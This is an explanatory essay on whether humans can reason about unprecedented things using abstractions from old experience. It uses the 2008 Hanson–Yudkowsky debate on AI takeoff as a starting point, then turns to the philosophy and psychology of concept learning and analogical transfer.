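# Whether humans can reason about the radically new with abstractions built from old experience

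## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

People often have to think about things nobody has met before, such as a new disease or a machine of a new design. In November 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued that they can do so only with abstractions, which are general descriptions they collected earlier while trying to understand older things. He was publicly debating the creation of artificial minds with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the theory of artificial intelligence (AI). But Hanson's account is about human knowledge in general, and readers can assess most of it without knowing anything about computers.

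### The hammer

An abstraction, in Hanson's sense, is a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest, which lets people compare things that otherwise differ. Hanson (2008), in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, gives the example of a hammer. Calculating the energy of its blow requires its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy that goes into recoil. Checking that a hand can hold it comfortably requires the radius of the handle, its friction and how well it absorbs shock. Volume and mass matter to someone carrying the hammer in a tool kit, and texture and colour to someone hanging it on a wall. In a lightning storm, its length and conductivity matter. An economist may need only its price and the number sold.

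Each of these descriptions of the hammer serves one purpose and is close to useless for the others, and none is the real one. Hanson concluded from this that nobody can say whether two things are similar before settling what the comparison is for. A hammer and a mask may have the same texture and colour balance, which matters if you are decorating a room but doesn't help you judge how hard the hammer is to carry.

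The argument also depended on how abstraction relates to analogy and to causal models. An analogy is an inference that one thing will behave like another because the two share features or relations. A causal model describes which parts of a system act on which others, and people use it to work out what the whole system will do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, illustrated the difference with the death of Socrates. One can predict by analogy that hemlock will kill Socrates, because he is human and other humans who drank it died. One can also predict it from a causal model of his biochemistry, in which coniine, the poison in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Someone who knows how organic molecules behave could make the second prediction without having seen anyone drink hemlock.

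A reader complained under the post that the comparison was rigged, since a small child could make the first prediction but the second takes a college education. The complaint seems fair, because the biochemist has much more knowledge as well as a different method, and the example does not separate the two.

### The debate on *Overcoming Bias*

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years in computer research. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In the last weeks of 2008, they argued about the future of AI on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and a selection of the comments.

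Yudkowsky and Hanson used "foom" to mean a scenario in which an AI improves itself, uses each improvement to make the next, and soon surpasses everyone else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a later review, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky gave the timescale as weeks or hours and expected the result to be far smarter than anything else around. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

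Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it can seem. Both thought machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Hanson doubted that the resulting growth would happen inside one project while the rest of the world stood still. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a reader, recalled in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Hanson expected a gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolution. But Hanson's own extrapolation had the world economy doubling every week to every month after the next transition, which is hardly gradual by ordinary standards.

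Hanson's doubts came from history. In the opening posts he cited Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who understood as early as 1962 that computers were tools for improving tools. Engelbart assembled a team to exploit this, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group with an AI to do better, if such a good head start got Engelbart nowhere near taking over the world.

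Hanson saw a larger pattern behind the Engelbart case. His work on long-run growth divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which the human economy doubled at a roughly steady rate, separated by rare, abrupt changes. His examples of these changes were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he sometimes added the first animal brains. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he wrote that economists "often offer insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations", and he treated the next such change as one of those situations.

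Yudkowsky had been hostile to this style of reasoning for years. Psychologists distinguish the outside view, which predicts from the record of similar cases, from the inside view, which predicts by working through the details of the case at hand. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky accepted that one can look up what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing. But he thought that picking one's own list of loosely similar events was a different activity, and that people who did it would find whatever list suited their thesis.

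Five months before the debate, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, set out his preferred alternative, which was to ask how a thing works inside rather than what it resembles. A computer chip adds numbers because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because its beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. It would add just as well in a world that had never had an abacus. His example of the mistake of relying on resemblance was people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because brains are also networks of neurons. A later commenter remarked that this passage "has aged poorly", which suggests that telling a superficial resemblance from a deep one in advance is harder than the chip example makes it seem.

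### 19 and 20 November 2008

On 19 November Yudkowsky posted an account of the origin of life. For nine billion years, he wrote, the universe contained no cumulative search. A star that burned long or brightly did not pass its advantages on to other stars. Then a molecule formed that copied itself. Some copies contained errors, some of those errors made the molecule better at copying itself, and everything alive descends from it. He argued that nobody could have foreseen this by extending earlier trends or by comparing the molecule to anything before it. Foreseeing it would have required modelling the causes in enough detail to picture a kind of search that had never existed. He added that he would probably not have managed this himself. Hanson replied that he disagreed with nothing important in the story.

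Hanson's *Abstraction, Not Analogy* appeared the same day. He objected to the framing that one side had surface analogies while the other had insight into the inner workings. He argued that both sides were choosing abstractions. His came from academic studies of innovation and economic growth, and in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were similar in the relevant way. Yudkowsky preferred the abstraction of an optimization process, meaning anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities, as natural selection and minds do. They had to settle which abstraction suited the purpose.

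Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the dawn of life as a whole resembled no other event, but its atoms behaved like all other atoms. So a causal model can handle something unprecedented if its parts are familiar enough and only their combination is new. He thought a self-improving AI was another such case. Hanson was exasperated ("have I completely failed to communicate here?"). He had just argued that analogy and causal modelling are two of many ways to reason with abstractions, and Yudkowsky was again treating them as the only two.

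Yudkowsky replied in full on 20 November, in *Whence Your Abstractions?* He held that an abstraction is a boundary around possible things, and that drawing one is an instruction to group those things together when predicting. The choice of boundary is therefore most of the argument, and someone who uses a single word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI has nearly completed their case by doing so. He therefore wanted to know where any given abstraction came from, and he applied this question to the hammer. Hanson had listed volume and mass as the features that decide how awkward a hammer is to carry in a tool kit. But a thin pin ten feet long has little volume or mass and would still be awkward to carry. Shape belongs on the list too, and one notices this by picturing someone trying to get the pin into the kit. Yudkowsky concluded that causal reasoning was implicitly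 choosing the abstraction.

Yudkowsky also objected that the hammer did not support Hanson's use of it. In his view, every item on Hanson's list assessed the hammer directly, and none drew a conclusion by classing it with other whole objects, as Hanson did when he classed AI with farming. This is partly right. But the knowledge that long metal things are dangerous in a storm does come from other objects, as Yudkowsky himself said a few lines earlier. That experience carries over from one object to another because they share a feature, even if they are otherwise different. His own point about atoms has the same structure, so he and Hanson were closer here than either seems to have noticed.

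In two short comments, Hanson answered that "everything is new to us at some point" and that people always make sense of new things with the abstractions they collected from old ones. He argued that even an analogy aims to assess a thing's own characteristics directly. His abstractions came from the growth literature, and thousands of researchers had tried them out for decades on systems that were, he granted, "like" the one in dispute at least in terms of those abstractions.

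### Three claims in one reply

Hanson's comments run together three claims, and they need different kinds of support.

The descriptive claim is that people always approach the new through abstractions drawn from old experience. A reader of Hanson's post went further and argued that all valid reasoning is analogy, because it works with concepts already in the mind and a new concept has to connect with those by some similarity. That conclusion looks wrong, because a new concept may need old ones without resembling them. For example, one can define a prime number using only counting and division, but a prime number is not similar to division.

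Yudkowsky never contested the modest form of the descriptive claim. In his June 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato defends predictions from past cases, and an invented opponent, Phaecrinon, defends engineers who calculate the behaviour of things nobody has built yet. Plato objects that the engineers assume each screw will behave as screws always have. Phaecrinon agrees at once and says that no one claims inside views are "generated purely from nothingness". The biochemist who predicts Socrates's death also uses a causal model whose parts she learned from older cases. Her model is an abstraction because it includes coniine and the nerve endings but leaves out his beard and his opinions.

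Hanson also can't have meant that people are stuck with the abstractions they already have. On 18 November he had complained that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions of his own, which had not been adopted by a wider community or proven over a long record of varied uses. That complaint assumes that people can create new abstractions and reason with them. The descriptive claim has to allow for this, presumably by saying that the new ones are made of older material.

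The relevance claim is that the past can be informative about a thing even if its exact details differ from everything before it. Hanson said this of the creation of designed minds, and it is hard to deny because it does not specify which part of the past is informative, or about what. Yudkowsky accepted that the past behaviour of atoms bears on the origin of life, but not that the growth rates after farming and industry bear much, if at all, on a self-improving AI. The relevance claim is compatible with either view of those growth rates.

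Hanson advises people to prefer abstractions that have already worked well elsewhere, and to vet an abstraction by testing it on well-known cases before trusting it on a little-known one. He has kept returning to this advice. In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, he called it his strongest advice for the non-academic circles whose conversation he enjoys, and said his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that people neglect it.

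The advice does not follow from the other two claims, though Hanson's comments can give the impression that it does. If everybody always uses abstractions gathered from the old, then Yudkowsky was also doing so when he talked about optimization, an idea he drew from natural selection and human design. Since the claim applies to both men, it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Advice also presupposes that people could do otherwise, so there is no point in recommending what they *always* do. The relevance claim does not support the advice either, since atoms and growth rates both belong to the past.

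The advice also assumes that success on familiar cases is a good sign of success on unfamiliar ones. That depends on whether the causes that made the abstraction work still operate in the new case. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power over several decades. By 2008 it had passed every available historical test. But human engineers were among its causes, and all the data came from engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. If minds a million times faster took over the engineering, the long record would be no reason to expect the old rate of progress. Yudkowsky predicted that progress would speed up in that case, but declined to say by how much.

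None of this makes the advice bad. Hanson had separate grounds for it, chiefly that new abstractions are very easy to invent and that people know enough about familiar cases to catch the useless ones. Yudkowsky countered that several rival abstractions can pass the same tests. The advice assumes that testing abstractions on familiar cases makes them more reliable, and its merits depend on the situation. Someone who doubted the descriptive claim, and believed that a few ideas have no source in earlier experience, could still think it wise to test those ideas on familiar cases first.

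Hanson also had limited confidence in his own tested abstractions. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. In an exchange under Yudkowsky's 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson agreed that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and said the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions are. By then Yudkowsky was calling the practice of trading rival lists of precedents "reference class tennis". A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate.

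### How new is new?

"New" covers several situations, and the three claims do not hold up equally well in all of them.

The mildest kind of novelty is a new case of a known type. Someone who has watched many people sleep can expect the next person to sleep for about eight hours. Such cases don't challenge any of the three claims, and the vetting advice works best here because the record covers the same type of thing. Relying on that record can even produce better predictions than detailed thought. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which was also when they said they had finished similar tasks in the past. They could have predicted this from memory, but they relied on a plan instead.

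Whether something is another case of the same type or a different type is a matter of degree. Phaecrinon points out that we can learn something about a cat from the record of human sleepers, but less than we can about another human. Plato replies that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, which is true if one has only seen human sleepers.

A new arrangement combines known parts in a way they have never been combined before. An everyday example is a bridge of novel design, whose strength engineers calculate before anyone drives across it. Another is the first Moon landing. Very few of the possible structures of metal, tubes and fuel will land on the Moon, and the engineers had to identify one of them with no earlier landing to consult. The descriptive claim fits these cases easily, since girders and rocket fuel are familiar. So does the relevance claim, provided one looks for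 the relevant past among the parts. The vetting advice is harder to apply, because it does not specify what should have passed the tests. The equations for steel have an excellent record. A generalization about earlier bridges may also have a good record, yet fail for a bridge that carries its load differently.

Bridges are a favorable example because engineers know their parts so precisely. Yudkowsky made the same reservation. In a post of 18 November, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he reserved exact calculation for problems whose pieces are individually predictable, and recommended past statistics for tasks that people have attempted many times in much the same way. He thought neither method would work for problems where the underlying causes have changed, including self-improving AI. For those, he thought one could only picture the causal process and accept loose, qualitative conclusions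 where the support strongly favored one side. By his own description, self-improving AI still combined similar parts in a new structure, so he and Hanson were mostly arguing about a new arrangement whose parts nobody understood very well. Hanson's abstractions had a track record with whole economies, but Yudkowsky wanted to start from the parts, where he had no record of successful calculation to cite.

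The third degree is a new kind, something that existing concepts cannot describe. For example, a woman born without a sense of smell might gain one in middle age and walk into a kitchen where someone is making coffee. Beforehand, she could say which molecules are in the air, that most people find them pleasant, and that the smell will be stronger near the pot. But she could not say what the smell is like, or work it out from sights and sounds. This case makes the descriptive claim harder to maintain. She does approach the experience with old abstractions, as Hanson would expect, but they describe only its surroundings, so the relevance claim holds only there. The vetting advice is of little help, since every abstraction she could test was made for something else.

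In Yudkowsky's story of the first replicator, a disembodied spirit has watched the universe up to that moment and has no concept of natural selection or intelligence, because neither exists yet. The spirit might grasp that some things will now be common because they copy themselves, but the idea of a squirrel would seem insane to it. The replicator could pass for a new kind of thing to this spirit, while a chemist who knows all about atoms and selection would see the same molecule as a new arrangement of atoms. How new a thing is therefore depends partly on what the observer already knows. Hanson came close to granting this in December, when Yudkowsky asked him how anyone could have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions testable before it appeared. Hanson answered that it was very hard to say, and that some possible observers may well not have had enough evidence to do a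 decent job.

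## Is every new idea built out of old ones?

Hanson's descriptive claim was that people always approach the new through abstractions drawn from old experience. The origin of concepts is a hard test of this claim because the new thing is itself a concept. For centuries philosophers have argued about where concepts come from, and in recent decades psychologists have studied young children as they acquired ideas they plainly lacked a year earlier.

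### Hume and the missing shade of blue

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), divided the contents of the mind into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and feelings as we experience them. Ideas are the fainter versions we later remember or imagine. Some ideas are complex, such as the idea of a golden mountain, which combines the ideas of gold and a mountain. Others, such as the idea of scarlet, are simple, meaning they cannot be divided into other ideas.

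Hume held that every simple idea copies an earlier impression. Commentators call this the copy principle, though the name is not Hume's (Higher Philosophy course notes). His evidence was everyday observation. We give a child the idea of scarlet or bitterness by showing her something scarlet or letting her taste something bitter. People who have never had the impression lack the idea.

The principle allows for new ideas that don't come from old ideas. Hume thought that only complex ideas come from earlier ones. A child who sees scarlet for the first time gains an idea that contains nothing she had before, and Hume would presumably have said the same of a woman who first smells coffee in middle age.

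Hume also described an exception. A man has had his sight for thirty years and knows every colour except one shade of blue. Someone lays out all the other shades of blue in order, from the deepest to the lightest, and the man notices a gap where two neighbouring shades differ more than the rest do. Hume expected nearly everyone to agree that the man can imagine the missing shade. Philosophy Level's *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue* reprints the passage in which he concedes that simple ideas are "not always, in every instance, derived from the correspondent impressions".

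Hume thought the missing shade of blue too unusual a case to matter, but some of his readers disagree. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, notes how often Hume insisted on the principle in his earlier *Treatise*. According to *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra*, the shade may well show that his empiricism rests on a mistake. Hume also used the principle to test philosophical terms, and he suspected that a term meant nothing if nobody could find the impression behind it. That test is less convincing if some ideas don't come from impressions.

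The man gets the missing shade from his old ideas by using the order among the shades he knows to fill the gap. He doesn't combine those shades, since a medium blue has no light part and dark part. He can do this only because he has a nearly complete series. The woman in the kitchen has no series of smells, so she has no gap to fill. Hume offered no test beyond asking his readers to agree, so the case is weak evidence even for the small step it describes.

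### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a basic concept

From the 1970s, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a much stranger conclusion. The psychologist Susan Carey, who rejects it, illustrates his starting point in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011). A child hears the word "blicket" and has to work out what it means. It could mean animal, dog or dalmatian. She tries one of these meanings, checks it against the things adults call blickets, and keeps it or tries another.

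If all learning works like this, then learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis about what the concept covers. But the child can't hypothesize that blickets are dogs unless she can already think about dogs, so testing can only show her that the word goes with a concept she already has.

A person can acquire complex concepts by combining ones she already has. Someone who can think about cows and about brown things can think about brown cows. But a basic concept has no parts, so she could learn it only by testing a hypothesis that already contained it. Fodor concluded that nobody learns basic concepts.

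Fodor then added that most of the concepts behind single words do not seem to break down into simpler ones. Attempts to define "cause", "good" or "dog" in purely sensory terms have failed. So he held, at least for a time, that people are born with the concepts that single words express, which would include "electron".

Few people can believe this about the concept of an electron, but the argument is hard to fault if all learning is hypothesis testing. If Fodor was right, Hanson's claim that people collect their abstractions while trying to understand older things would be true only of complex abstractions.

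Carey accepts that learning is, broadly, hypothesis testing. But she argues against Fodor that learners sometimes have to build the means of stating a hypothesis before they can test it, and she thinks we can watch children do this as they learn to count.

### How children come to understand counting

Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that infants start with some ability to deal with quantity. They can keep track of three or four separate things at once. A baby who watches someone put crackers into two buckets will use this ability to choose which bucket to crawl to. But the baby has only a mental marker for each cracker, and no symbol for how many there are. Infants can also judge the rough size of larger collections, but their accuracy depends on the ratio between the sizes, so they can't tell ten from eleven. Children's ability to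 learn language adds distinctions such as singular and plural. None of these abilities can represent exactly ten, "let alone 342,689,455".

Middle-class American children learn to recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, and they also learn to go through the motions of counting when asked "how many?". For another year and a half or two years, the list means as little to them as "a, b, c, d", and they don't understand how counting shows the number of things.

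Children learn the meanings of the first few number words one at a time. A young two-year-old knows what "one" means and treats all other number words as a kind of plural. About seven to nine months later she knows "two", but "three" and "five" still mean roughly "some" to her. Then she works out "three", and after that "four".

Psychologists find these stages with several tasks. They ask a child to make a set of a given number, or to estimate how many things are in a set. They also tell her how many things are in a set, add one more, and see whether she knows the new number. A child who knows only "one" and "two" in one task knows only those words in the others, and once she succeeds at one task with larger numbers, she succeeds at all of them. The tasks make quite different demands, so it is unlikely that she understands counting all along and merely finds one kind of test confusing.

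Carey calls the process behind the final step Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. It needs a placeholder structure, a set of symbols the learner can use before knowing what they stand for. Here the placeholder is the memorised list, which at first has no meaning beyond its order.

Separately, the child has attached the first four words to models of small sets in her long-term memory. For "two" she has a model of two individuals, and she applies the word to any collection she can match with it one to one. Eventually she notices that the same four words begin her list. Each step from one of these words to the next corresponds to adding one thing to the set. She concludes that the next word always means one more. "Seven" now has an exact meaning for her, though she never had a mental model of seven things.

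If this is right, the child did not test the hypothesis that "seven" means seven, because she could not have stated it. In a commentary printed with Carey's précis, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that Fodor's argument fails even earlier, when the child learns "one". At first the word was only a sound to her, and her mental marker for a single object was not a symbol for a number. She came to associate the two because both tended to occur when one object was present. Shea thinks this association produced a new symbol without any reasoning from older concepts. Fodor had assumed that any psychological explanation of how someone gets a concept must show a rational step from concepts she already has.

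### The twins who learned different numbers

In a 2004 essay, Carey had already described how children get from the first few number words to the rest. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) objected to this step in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both have just concluded that each number word means one more than the word before it.

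Fran goes on to learn the usual English number words. A "diabolic parent" teaches Jan a list of ten words that starts again after "nine", so she says "none" for ten cookies and "one" for eleven or twenty-one. Jan follows the rule by moving to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her words form a circle, so she isn't using the natural numbers, which go on forever and have a first number with nothing before it.

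Rips and colleagues argue that this is more than the usual difficulty with generalising, which is that any set of observations fits many patterns. When the twins adopt the rule, neither has heard a number word beyond "nine", so "the next word" means nothing to them past that point and they aren't choosing between two ways of continuing.

The rule would work if the twins also knew three facts about the list: its first word never follows another word, no word follows two different words, and every word on it can be reached from the first by repeatedly moving to the next. But these are the axioms that the mathematician Richard Dedekind used in 1888 to define the natural numbers. A child who understands them already has the concept, so Carey's step would presuppose what it was meant to explain.

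Carey can answer part of this objection, because it targets a stronger claim than her 2011 account makes. She says that the number words capture "one more" at least within the child's finite list, and she treats the understanding that there is no highest number as a further addition. While both twins stop at "nine", both mean exactly seven by "seven", which neither could think before. Rips and colleagues allow something close to this, since they grant that the step may teach children that the numbers they can count to are separate rather than a continuous quantity. Their objection does seem right about the infinite series, which must have another source. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), Carey still defends bootstrapping as a source of new representational resources.

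Rips and Susan Hespos raised another problem in a commentary printed with Carey's précis. They asked why, if a definite mental process turns old concepts into new ones, the same process doesn't also provide a translation between them, which would make the new concepts expressible in the old ones. One possible answer is that a procedure for acquiring a concept need not define it. We can describe every step by which a child arrives at "seven", but a child who hasn't taken those steps can't use the description to think about seven things. Still, this answer requires the final leap to add something that was missing from the ingredients, and nobody has a full account of such leaps.

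Elizabeth Spelke, Carey's colleague at Harvard, doubts that children come to understand number words through the order of the counting list. She suggests that they combine their exact grasp of small sets with their rough sense of larger quantities. When experimenters teach "four" to children who know the words only up to "three", the children confuse it with five more often than with distant numbers, as one would expect if they relied on the rough sense. She adds that people can know a sequence by heart without easy access to its order. For example, she has to run through the United States anthem to say whether "stripes" or "gleaming" comes first. On Spelke's account, children combine concepts they already have, much as Fodor supposed. Counting is Carey's best case, but it doesn't settle whether a new concept can be more than a combination of old ones.

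### Maxwell's field

Children also get their list of number words from adults. People who face something nobody has encountered before can't borrow a placeholder, so a case in which somebody had to invent one matters more for Hanson's claim.

In another commentary on Carey, Karenleigh Overmann, Thomas Wynn and Frederick Coolidge asked how anyone first made a number list. They suggested strings of beads, because beads are separate, stay in order on the string, and each add the same amount. Archaeologists have found shell beads about 77,000 years old at Blombos Cave in South Africa. Overmann and her colleagues say they don't know whether counting began this way.

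The record is much better for the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. In 1861 and 1862 he published *On Physical Lines of Force*, in which he tried to explain the electrical and magnetic effects that Michael Faraday and others had discovered. He pictured space as full of tiny spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction would rub against each other where they touch, so he put small movable particles between them, like the idle wheels that let two gears turn the same way. *Maxwell, Boltzmann, and Hertz on Models and Analogies in Physics* (Howard, 2012) quotes a passage in which he describes an electric current as a movement of these particles.

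Every part of Maxwell's vortex model was familiar from machines and fluids, but no known object combined them, so Maxwell had to invent the object he used as an analogy. *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* (Nappo, 2021) describes how he decided, partly for mechanical reasons, that the material in the model had to be elastic, somewhere between rigid and fluid. That led him to add a term, the displacement current, to Ampère's law, which relates electric currents to magnetism. The term implies that a changing electric field produces magnetism even in empty space, where no charge is flowing. Physicists kept the term but dropped the vortices, which *How fictional models shape science* (Morrison, 2014) treats as a fiction.

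Nancy Nersessian, who studies how scientists form concepts, used this case to ask how anyone can make a new representation out of existing ones. Davies (1999) summarises her answer, which she calls generic modelling. A geometer who uses a drawing of one triangle to prove something about all triangles ignores the particular lengths in it. Maxwell similarly ignored whatever was special to wheels and vortices and kept the relations that any system of that type would have. He then applied these abstract relations to electricity and magnetism. The resulting laws do not map back onto the mechanical systems he started from, so the field is not an unusual arrangement of wheels and fluid.

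One can argue that Maxwell did not get beyond his old concepts, if existing mathematics counts among them. He wrote the laws of the electromagnetic field in mathematics that was mostly not new. On this view, he recombined mathematical ideas and used the wheels in his mechanical model only to find the right combination.

### A strong reading and a weak one

Whether Maxwell's field counts against the descriptive claim depends on how one reads it. On a strong reading, every new concept is a recombination of old ones, so people could have expressed it, perhaps at great length, in the concepts they already had. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence call this the building blocks model in their commentary on Carey. They reject it, but think Fodor and nearly all empiricists took it for granted. On a weak reading, people start from old concepts but may end up with one they could not have expressed before.

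Children's ideas about weight are a clearer problem for the strong reading than counting is. Many children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs zero grams. Carey argues that they have a single notion, roughly how heavy a thing feels, where adults have both weight and density. They can't use that notion to state a rule for which objects float. If a teacher tells them that density is weight divided by volume, they understand at most that one thing equals another divided by a third.

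One teaching programme confronts students with a contradiction in their beliefs. They think a grain of rice weighs nothing, yet they also think fifty grains weigh something. Later they work with drawings of dots in boxes, where the number of dots represents weight, the number of boxes represents volume and the number of dots per box represents density. Students who succeed replace a single concept with separate concepts of weight and density. They could not have defined either one using the old concept, because it did not distinguish between them.

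A defender of the strong reading can reply that recombination includes more than joining parts, perhaps also filling a gap in a series, drawing an analogy or generalising from three cases to all cases. But if every process that starts from old concepts counts as recombination, the strong reading no longer differs from the weak one.

The 2008 argument depends only on the weak reading. Hanson commented under *Whence Your Abstractions?* that people make sense of new things "by using the abstractions we have collected". Someone can apply an old abstraction to a new thing and form a different abstraction as a result. Hanson's complaint about Yudkowsky's untested abstractions also fits this reading, since it allowed for new abstractions.

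Some concepts may not come from experience, though. Newborn chicks can represent objects, and human infants do so by two months of age. At that age, infants also expect solid things not to pass through each other, even in situations they have hardly ever seen, such as a rod going into a cylinder. Carey takes this as evidence that people are born with some of their concepts. Others think infants could learn them very early, and the dispute is still open.

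No observation could count against the weak reading under Carey's definition of "innate", because she would classify any concept that appeared without precursors as unlearned. In her reply to commentators, Carey argues that learning operates on representations, so the first learning must use unlearned ones. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard objected that evolution must once have produced representations out of something that was not a representation, and asked why infants couldn't do the same. Carey answered that a representation with such an origin would be innate by her definition, because it did not come from learning.

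One testable version of the idea is that people's old concepts always shape their first understanding of a new thing. It would be false if learners made early mistakes unrelated to what they already believed, but the evidence here points the other way. Two-year-olds take "five" to mean "some", and older children treat fractions as if they were counting numbers. According to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT, an American admissions test, still don't understand fractions and decimals. These few well-studied cases support "usually" better than Hanson's "always". The first smell of coffee is an exception only as a sensation, because Hanson was talking about making sense of things.

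Even this version puts no limit on how far someone can move away from the concepts they started with. If they move far enough, Hanson's advice to prefer tested abstractions becomes harder to follow, because the old concepts' track record does not carry over to the new one. In 1862 people knew a great deal about wheels and fluids, but that knowledge could not confirm the displacement current. Physicists had to test it with electrical experiments, and the decisive ones came in the late 1880s, when Heinrich Hertz produced the electromagnetic waves that Maxwell's theory predicted.

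## How do people carry an abstraction into a new situation, and how often do they fail?

Hanson said that people make sense of new things with the abstractions they have collected. To do this, a person has to think of the right abstraction and see how it applies. Psychologists call it transfer when someone uses what they learned in one situation to deal with another. In their experiments, most people can apply an old case once they are told that it might help, but far fewer think of it by themselves.

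### The atom and the solar system

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of how people carry an abstraction into a new situation in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She held that people draw an analogy by matching the relations within two situations and mostly ignoring the attributes of the things in them. An attribute, such as "yellow", describes one thing, while a relation, such as "revolves around", links two. Higher-order relations link other relations, as when one body's pull on another *causes* the second to circle the first.

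Suppose a student knows some astronomy and is trying to understand the hydrogen atom. She has heard only that it contains a heavy nucleus and a much lighter electron, and that the two attract each other. This reminds her of the solar system, where a heavy sun and a much lighter planet also attract each other. She pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, giving each only one partner. She ignores the sun's color and heat. She even ignores one relation, that the sun is hotter than the planet, because it has nothing to do with why the planet moves as it does. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations "systematicity".

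In the solar system, the attraction and the difference in mass between the sun and the planet explain why the planet circles the sun. The student then applies this explanation to the atom and infers that the electron circles the nucleus, which nobody had told her.

She then has to check the conclusion, because an atom differs from the solar system in ways that could make it wrong. The force in the atom is electrical, but that difference is harmless because the force weakens with distance in the same way as gravity. Two other differences are more serious. An electric charge moving in a circle gives off energy, so according to the physics of 1911 the electron should spiral into the nucleus almost at once. And a planet can orbit at any distance, whereas hydrogen gives off light only in particular colours, which suggests that its electron can have only particular energies. In 1913 the physicist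 Niels Bohr kept the orbits but allowed only some of them, and in the 1920s physicists gave up definite orbits altogether. The student could not have learned about these problems from astronomy, because finding them takes facts about electricity and light.

Finally, she may keep what the two cases have in common. In notes on Gentner's theory, Davies gives "central force system" as the abstract description that covers both. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that people are more likely to keep such a pattern if they have a label for it. This step makes Hanson's distinction between abstraction and analogy less sharp, since people form some abstractions by drawing an analogy and then dropping the details of both cases.

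### The general and the tumour

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path. Weak rays would harm neither. One good solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects found it, both with prompting.

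Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first gave students a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and a large force would set off the mines. The general divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In the first experiment, ten students read this story and were free to use it as a hint for the tumour problem. All ten found the solution with many weak rays, though three needed a reminder to look back at the story. None of the ten students without a story found it. In a larger experiment, again with the hint, 76% of students with the story found the solution, compared with 8% of those without it.

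Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would use the general's story without a hint. Students memorised three stories, with the general's second, for what they were told was a test of recall. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. In one group, 12 students were told that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved the problem. Only 3 of the 15 students who were not told this solved it. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

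In a final experiment, with no other stories to distract them, 41% of the students who had read about the general solved the problem before getting a hint, and 76% had solved it after the hint. Across the experiments, at most 10% of students solved the problem unaided, 20 to 41% after the story alone, and 76 to 100% after the story and a hint.

The hint contained no information about how the general resembled the doctor. Most students could work that out for themselves, so they had the old case and were able to apply it. But the hint was still generous, because students learned from it that a useful case existed and had at most three stories to try. As Gick and Holyoak pointed out, nobody can try everything in their memory this way.

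These small experiments tested American undergraduates on a single target problem, so the exact percentages don't matter much. Gick and Holyoak also suspected that the recall test made students concentrate on the story's wording and so miss its general structure.

The old case could also do harm. The problem ruled out operating, but 80% of students who read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines proposed an operation or a tube through the stomach wall, compared with half of those without a story. Even the helpful story, which gave students a good answer, led them to come up with fewer other reasonable ideas. In the larger experiment, 28% of students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the attack on the fortress.

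### Two stories are better than one

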